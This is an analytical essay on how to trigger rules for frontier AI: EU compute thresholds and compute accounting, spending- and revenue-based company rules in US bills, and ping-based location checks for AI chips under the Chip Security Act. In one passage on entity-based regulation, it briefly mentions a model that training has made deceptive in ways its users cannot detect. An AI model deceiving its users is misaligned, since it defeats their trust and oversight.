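France and Germany want to raise the EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that both governments hoped to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, arguing that the existing threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic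 risk and that the regulator can examine only a limited number of models.

Erben and colleagues want to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but their threshold of 10^26 would have caught only two models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's list. As training runs grew, more models would soon have crossed it, but further growth would then make it too low. Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the models with a numerical estimate would have exceeded it.

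In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that in April 2026, four months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission's independent scientific advisers met in Brussels on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the subjects of their initial work, but not the threshold.

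### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Researchers keep finding ways to produce the same abilities with less computation. Let *k* be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that takes 10^25 operations now will take 10^25/*k* in a year and 10^25/*k*^*t* after *t* years. It will be available at a tenth of the original compute when *k*^*t* = 10, or

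*t* = log 10 / log *k*

If the requirement halves every year, *k* is 2 and this takes 3.3 years. If it halves every eight months, *k* is about 2.8 and it takes 2.2 years. At *k* = 4 it takes 1.7 years. These values are illustrative because *k* is hard to measure. A clean measurement would require training large models repeatedly, with and without each new technique, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They suggest that regulators pay for a few targeted experiments of this kind.

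Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train, but Epoch AI's benchmark method estimated 4.6 × 10^24, so the model performed like one trained with several times its compute. Some of that gap may be error in the method. If all of it is real, DeepSeek was ahead of its contemporaries by about a year and a half of progress at *k* = 2.8.

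Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With *k* at 2.8, a developer in the middle of 2025 could match it with 2.1 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU line. Over the same 2.2 years, training runs that grew fourfold a year would have become about 21 times larger. The fixed line therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, while new models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023 fall below it.

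Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler interpret the EU's definition, which refers to the most advanced models, to mean that the threshold should rise with the frontier, so that regulators can examine new abilities early. But someone worried about a particular ability, such as coaching a would-be terrorist through making a weapon, needs the threshold to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. At *k* = 2.8, it would have to fall to 10^23 within four and a half years. A training run of that size costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the rule would cover many university laboratories. The rule would then lose one of its main advantages, and the regulator would have far more models to examine than it could handle.

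Compute thresholds set for general-purpose models are too high to catch some dangerous specialised ones. Biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the second threshold made sense, because scaling laws are not well established for such tools and data quality matters much more.

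### Computation outside the main run

Compute was a better proxy when nearly all of it went into pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model afterwards, usually added about 1%, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also pointed out that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that if fine-tuning counted, developers would have to update the total every time anyone fine-tuned a copy.

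Reasoning models, which came later, learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, software scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. R1's 20% was an early sign of a shift, and Erben and colleagues, including Heim, admit they probably would not have expected it a year earlier. They recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters.

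Reinforcement learning also makes the simple formula unreliable, because the model's attempts can use far more compute than learning from them. In the extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The imbalance is smaller for language models, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, but the formula still undercounts their compute if the token count leaves out text the model generated and then discarded.

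The training compute total excludes computation at the time of use, which is the source of inference gain. Because o1 and o3 rely so heavily on this computation, Epoch did not try to infer their training compute from their scores. Regulators can't rely on a standard conversion rate to fix this either. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the rate between training compute and computation at use could vary by task.

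CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more generally that the EU's reliance on a single compute threshold is a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how engineers build things. The history of reasoning models supports this objection, because legislators chose the threshold when pre-training dominated, and the industry changed its methods before the Commission could impose fines.

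### What belongs in the count

When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model, its training compute depends heavily on which operations are counted. A company might use a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those answers, which takes 7 × 10^23. The student's training compute is 7 × 10^23 if only its own training counts, 1.5 × 10^24 if generating the answers also counts, and about 4 × 10^25 if the teacher's training counts too. Only the last figure is above the EU line.

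Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count everything a project consumed, including trial versions that were later abandoned. Otherwise, a company could train ten versions of a model, keep the best and report a tenth of the computation. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They point out that this figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's abilities.

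The proposals give different answers on several common activities:

| Activity | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the final model | Leave out | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Having a model write training text that other projects could reuse | Leave out | Leave out | Count, if the developer bore the cost |
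| Training runs that the developer abandoned | Leave out | Leave out | Count |

The AI Act's explanatory text counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues therefore take a narrower approach to reusable training text than the law they were advising on.

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind models and data that a developer downloads for free, because nobody can trace it and anyone else could download them too. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its own half-trained model, downloading it again and restarting its compute count from zero. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. That would delay the workaround, but a company could still use it by waiting longer.

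Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They consider this harmless because thresholds work in factors of ten. But the legal threshold is an exact number, so a developer with a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 19% of it, report 9.7 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold.

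Strict counting also causes problems. If a developer merges two separately trained models, adding their compute together exaggerates the danger because their abilities don't add up. Counting safety work would also give a company near the threshold a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues exempt work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can justify its claim that the work doesn't increase capability. They acknowledge that companies like to present ordinary improvements as safety measures. They also propose a separate threshold for money spent, since a developer can use less compute by paying people to write training data.

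To catch false reports, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, protect employees who report violations, and ask cloud companies for their records. Investigating unusually good performance would also flag honest developers with better algorithms. Obtaining cloud records may require new legislation, because it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand them. So although outsiders could verify compute in principle, the EU still largely takes companies at their word. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter sent to EU leaders in November 2026. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

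### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler can answer many of the objections to compute thresholds because they would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to determine how dangerous a model is. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would report to the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. The EU already regulates online platforms this way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks, although a platform of that size could be harmless.

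When a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some reporting and testing but can ask to be released from the other requirements. That is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches too many models. It helps much less with the models the threshold misses, because no one has to examine them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same rules, but it must first learn that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. If a small model is unexpectedly capable, someone has to evaluate it in time, and the compute trigger was supposed to make that unnecessary. User numbers are easier to obtain as evidence of impact, but they only become large after release.

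If evaluation always lags, using a compute threshold to select models for evaluation won't protect anyone, because the results will come too late. The only protection comes from duties that apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept some of these, such as strong security for a model's weights, as long as the developer may relax it after showing that the model doesn't need it. The EU's presumption also counts doubt against the company. However, a company that wants to rebut it will probably point to the model's low test scores, which never prove that a model lacks an ability, so the Commission would have to be hard to persuade.

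As a rule of thumb, Heim and Koessler suggest attaching lighter, less final duties to cruder proxies. They assume that better information will follow. If it never does, a regulator who follows the rule has to keep the duties light. Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few well-resourced companies exceed them, where they think heavier duties can be justified.

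## Rules triggered by the size of the company

The compute total of a released model leaves out much of what a frontier developer does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. An entity-based law could count all of this spending and place its duties on the company. Like a compute threshold, it can take effect before anyone has tested a model.

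*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is the main proposal. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what a covered company would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

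### Why regulate the company

Companies change more slowly than models. California's SB 1047 had a trigger of 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released the small reasoning model o1-mini. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A spending trigger would have needed no revision for the new reasoning technique, because OpenAI was already one of the biggest spenders. Legislators without a technical background can also understand budgets more easily than training methods.

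This argument applies better to the names of the leading companies than to the amounts they spend. A developer's research budget that doubles every year grows from $250 million to $1 billion in two years. Legislators would have to revise a fixed dollar threshold too, although they would at least understand what it measures.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that no rule about individual models would address. A developer might guard a powerful training algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on its staff, strategy and other software. Two models can also be more dangerous together, for instance if one is a very capable agent without secret biological knowledge and the other is a weak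 model that has it.

They are just as sceptical of rules on how people use AI. If training has made a model deceptive, its users will rarely be able to tell. Such rules can also apply very widely. Under one Texas bill, they argue, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company because they think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug. American law regulates drugs mainly product by product. A drug takes years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after shipping a pill will normally make that pill more dangerous. Financial services change faster, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law often regulates the bank itself. The developer of an AI system similarly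 keeps running and changing it, while attackers look for new ways around its safeguards.

The comparison fits a model that runs on its developer's own servers. An open-weight model is more like the pill because the developer has already shipped it, but unlike the pill, it can be altered by anyone with a copy.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and give them tools, so a law that demands a report on each new model has to specify which of these changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running, and disclose major decisions between those reports.

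### The reward for not looking

A law could instead apply only to developers whose models turn out to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not investigating. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, and that the resulting legal duties would cost $50 million. Running the test would then cost a developer $16 million on average, and skipping it would cost nothing. The law would therefore discourage the research most needed to apply it, since the public relies heavily on developers for knowledge of these risks.

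If the trigger is size, the company must pay the $50 million whatever the test shows, and testing costs only the $1 million. But some duties within the law may still depend on what the company finds. A large developer that must tighten security only after discovering a dangerous capability saves money by not discovering it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reporting duty would help, because the company would have to disclose which tests it had run, and outsiders could see what it had neglected to test.

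They don't entirely rule out a trigger based on danger. They write that it might be reasonable to cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, but they would want lawmakers to draft such a rule cautiously while experts still disagree about what those capabilities are and how to detect them.

### Spending, compute or both

Legislators can base the trigger on spending alone, on either spending or compute, or on both together. These options would treat a hypothetical company, Larkfield, differently if the thresholds were $1 billion of research spending in the current year and a single training run of more than 10^26 operations at any time. Larkfield spends heavily on many medium-sized models in its first year and trains a very large one in its second. It then cuts its research budget but keeps selling access to the large model.

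| Year | Research spending | Largest run so far | Spending alone | Spending or compute | Spending and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 | $1.3 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3 | $0.4 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The third year is worrying, because the model is as dangerous as before and Larkfield has less money to guard it. A longer accounting period would fix this. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a later draft statute (Ball, 2025), proposed a threshold of $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. Larkfield's total is $2.9 billion, so the draft would still cover it. The change also lowers the threshold a great deal, to an average of $333 million a year. A Michigan bill sets it lower still. According to Reason Foundation's *California's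 AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model.

The "or" form misses the fewest dangerous developers and the "and" form misses the most. If a spending test missed 20% of them and a compute test independently missed 30%, "or" would miss 6% and "and" would miss 44%. But developers that spend little also tend to use little compute, so the two tests would often miss the same developers, and "or" would miss more than 6%. Both forms also bring back the disputes over how to count compute.

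American legislators have mostly required companies to meet both a compute threshold and a size threshold, with size measured by revenue instead of spending. Under California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, a company becomes a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had annual revenue above $500 million. In July 2025, a California Assembly analysis described a new revenue threshold of $100 million, meant to spare smaller startups. By September, a second Assembly analysis listed the increase to $500 million among the changes made to address opposition.

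New York originally defined large developers by their compute spending, with thresholds of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. The old test would have covered a different and potentially broader set of companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to meet compute, revenue and spending thresholds to fall into its higher tiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

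If evaluation lags, revenue is a worse trigger than spending. A developer spends money on a model before it exists but earns most of the revenue after people have started using it, and both states look at the previous year's revenue. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball's commentary on the draft statute, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research and intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence". A revenue test might never cover it in time. Ball contrasts it with Character.AI, which has very popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to meet the draft's spending test.

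### Staying below the line

A company could avoid the rules by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Similarly, Toner and Fist note in their summary of workshops on how to define frontier AI that many Americans split up large bank transactions because institutions must report those above $10,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, in banking, labour and bankruptcy law among others. An attempt to split up a frontier company would also be obvious, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

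This is a good answer, and Ball's draft makes it a rule by adding up the spending of all affiliates. Affiliates include any entity that holds 25% of another's votes, can appoint most of its board or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. This still leaves a gap when a company outsources work to an independent one. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article, warns that size thresholds can favour large buyers who leave the regulated work to small, exempt suppliers.

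Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research. Ball's draft includes spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier work, which could be disputed at a company like Google that does many other things. The FRONTIER Act's definition, in the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just under the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

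Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high size threshold favours startups over incumbents, because it exempts startups from the cost of compliance, which falls on the biggest companies. Critics worry that a threshold would discourage companies approaching it from growing. Out of Control compares this effect to that of French labour rules that begin at fifty employees, which give firms a reason to stay small, and Brookings mentions similar fears of a "regulatory cliff".

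How much this matters depends on how heavy the duties are. If they cost $10 million a year, a company that reaches $1 billion in annual research spending would pay 1% of that budget, and few companies would give up a place at the frontier to avoid that. Nuclear-style licensing would be a much heavier burden, and Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing or entry requirements may protect incumbents at the expense of competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore convincing for light duties but much less so for heavy ones.

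### Capable developers the line misses

Companies that build on other people's models mostly fall outside these laws. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most such applications are harmless, but Goemans and colleagues argue that if a system is much more capable than the model inside it, its provider is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. They admit that it would be hard to find the few providers with such systems among the huge number of providers.

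Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against model-based rules by pointing out that the tools and software around a model can create much of the danger. Yet their sample trigger counts only spending on developing or training models. A company that spent $2 billion building agents around a rival's model could argue that none of it counted. A broader definition of research would close this gap but would also cover many ordinary software companies.

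Rules triggered by company size can reach some foreign developers. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, wherever they are based, so a company that wants American customers has a reason to comply. A foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the United States has much less reason to. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't explain how their trigger would apply abroad, where a regulator would also find it harder to check a private company's accounts.

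Some of these developers build capable models while spending relatively little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* (杨, 2026) reports that Zhipu spent a total of 2.13 billion yuan, or about $300 million, on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Zhipu would stay well below $1 billion a year but pass Ball's 36-month threshold in 20 months. *AI Economics in the East*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 ranked behind only Anthropic's model on the Arena leaderboard. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so this is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but it suggests that spending is an imprecise guide to capability.

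One reason is that followers can skip the failed experiments. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. The frontier company's $5 billion would then reflect the cost of being first. *Out of Control* objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trains it.

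A spending trigger can impose duties on a large developer before it publishes an open-weight model, but the people who later download and modify the model may spend almost nothing. Goemans and colleagues list open-weight models and decentralised development among the risks that entity-based rules struggle to address.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the general objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They still want rules for the largest companies, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. A second entity-based law might cover smaller firms building a certain kind of risky system if their number were manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation.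 They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risk. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and expect the defenders to need frontier models.

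## Controls built into AI chips

A foreign developer that spends little and sells nothing in the United States can avoid an American rule based on company size, but it still needs AI chips. A few companies design these chips, and each chip is a physical object, so a regulator can count them and find out where they are without waiting to learn what any model can do. This information also stays accurate longer than a test result, because a new scaffold can suddenly change a model's abilities without changing the number of chips in a building.

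The same chips can train and run a model, so controls on them can also cover the capability a model gains from using more compute at inference, which a training-compute threshold misses.

Regulators lose track of AI chips once companies sell them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that nobody could know where a chip was or who owned it after its export. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to fix this. Most of the practical work on them has gone into enforcing American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

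### From reporting to refusing

Location checks are the least ambitious mechanism, and they are already in use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most AI companies use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits.

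The next step up is attestation, in which each chip uses a secret cryptographic key stored on it to sign a message stating which chip it is and which firmware (built-in software) it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which can't be forged without the secret key. Fleet Intelligence already relies on attestation. But Nvidia supports it only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

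Evidence of workload would show what the chips had computed. In one design, chips record a signed digital fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals during training. The developer later hands over the training data, the code and saved copies of the model. A verifier picks some segments of the run at random, repeats them and checks that the results match the fingerprints. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments and the verifier repeated 60 of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment would be

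1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

In a run of 10,000 segments, the verifier would repeat only 0.6% of the computation. It has to accept an approximate match, because the same calculation can give slightly different last digits on different chips. The verifier must also know about all the developer's chips, since the developer could declare one run honestly and carry out another on undeclared chips.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this on small models, but no regulator uses it for frontier training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed several unsolved problems in 2024, including how to keep the extra computation manageable across a large cluster and how to prevent the technology from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance.

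Expiring licences would go beyond reporting. A chip would work for a set period or number of operations, then stop or slow down until its owner installed a new signed licence. The licence on a smuggled chip would run out, and the chip's owner couldn't easily renew it. For AI chips this is only a proposal, at least as a regulatory tool.

A limit on connecting many chips would restrict the size of a training run directly. Suppose the hardware let no more than 256 Nvidia A100s work together. At 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week each, they would reach the European Union's threshold in

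10^25 / (256 × 1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 206 weeks

or almost four years. With chips ten times as fast it would take less than five months, so the limit would have to tighten as chips improved. A limit that a regulator could adjust is also only a proposal. A cruder version has been on sale: after the first export controls, Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on it, which suggests that slowing the connections is a weak obstacle to a skilled team.

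One proposed device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would combine several of these functions. It is a secure processor that accompanies an AI chip and enforces rules about its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because a regulator could apply the rules remotely wherever the chip was.

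### How a ping locates a chip

The simplest check that is hard to fake measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message, or ping. It works like this:

1. Before export, the manufacturer records the chip's public key and approved destination in a registry.
2. A landmark server, a computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
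4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the response in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

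*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2

A response after 12 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the large island to its south, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cable routes are rarely straight and routers and the chip itself add delay. An owner can also delay the response on purpose. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. However, radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a chip that responds over a long radio link could be farther away than the fibre limit. A cautious regulator would therefore use a limit of 1,800 km, which would still rule out Hainan.

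A quick response is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is ambiguous. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be in Shenzhen or a few streets from the server on a bad connection. Pings from several servers narrow down the location because each response time sets a maximum distance from that server, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses ways of finding the most likely point from such measurements. Location is still hard to verify in permitted places close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a server there would need a response within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could push the response past that limit.

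The scheme depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracts the key and installs it in a small computer next to the landmark server, that computer can respond in the chip's place while the chip runs in another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that pings also offer little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored. Smugglers can also keep chips permanently off the internet. A regulator would then know only that some chips were not responding, which is a reason to send an inspector.

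However, an earlier IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only version of ping-based verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It found that pings are harder to spoof than GPS and, though far less precise, are precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### Smuggling and the CSET study

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them might divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his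 company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The most thorough assessment of how to catch them is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise about the assessment, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026, and it is about four times the number of chips that Fleet Intelligence covers.

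Estimates of this kind are very uncertain because researchers must infer the undetected cases from the detected ones. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. The total is 100,000 if they have missed half of the trade and 500,000 if they have missed 90%. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to show how much an estimate depends on the assumed share of undetected smuggling.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared five kinds of method: physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

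They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each of the two remaining methods would be expected to find for its cost. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The ranking therefore seems robust to the assumptions they varied, but this doesn't establish that pings would stop much smuggling. Location checks would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

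The study also found serious limitations. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, according to Voltgrid News, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip. Feldgoise recommends adding physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious cases. BIS would need people to do this, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency for 2027 would fully close its resource gap.

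### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. Much of the industry opposed the bill. But in November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House version, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible.

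According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require mechanisms that are "feasible and appropriate" at that date. It defines these mechanisms broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware, and periodic on-site audits or inventories. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

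The breadth of that definition is worrying because the Commerce Department could let exporters comply by using inventory software alone, which CSET judged insecure. The bill would achieve much more if the department required pings or unannounced inspections.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures gained momentum in November, when Congress began investigating reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China and questions about Huang's ties to a former executive of an Nvidia customer in Singapore. By 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip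 exports to China (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December when he agreed to attach all three measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the most important choice, which of the two to require, would still be open after the vote.

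The bill could still change or fail. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published on the day of Scott's decision. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending it contains.

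### Objections and replies

Many engineers dislike the idea of adding a remote function to a chip that runs banks and hospitals, because attackers may find a way to exploit it. The risk from a ping seems modest, because the chip only has to sign a random number, which reveals nothing about its owner's data. Recent chips can already do this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Whether that is true depends on what else the software collects, and Nvidia's tool does use other data from the server. A function that can disable a chip is much more dangerous, since anyone who stole the signing keys could shut down data centres.

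This is also why the argument over kill switches has become confused. The Chip Security Act excludes them and a location check doesn't need one, so opponents who attack the bill as a remote off switch are wrong about what it contains. But an expiring licence would work as a kill switch, so their objection would deserve an answer if lawmakers proposed such a licence.

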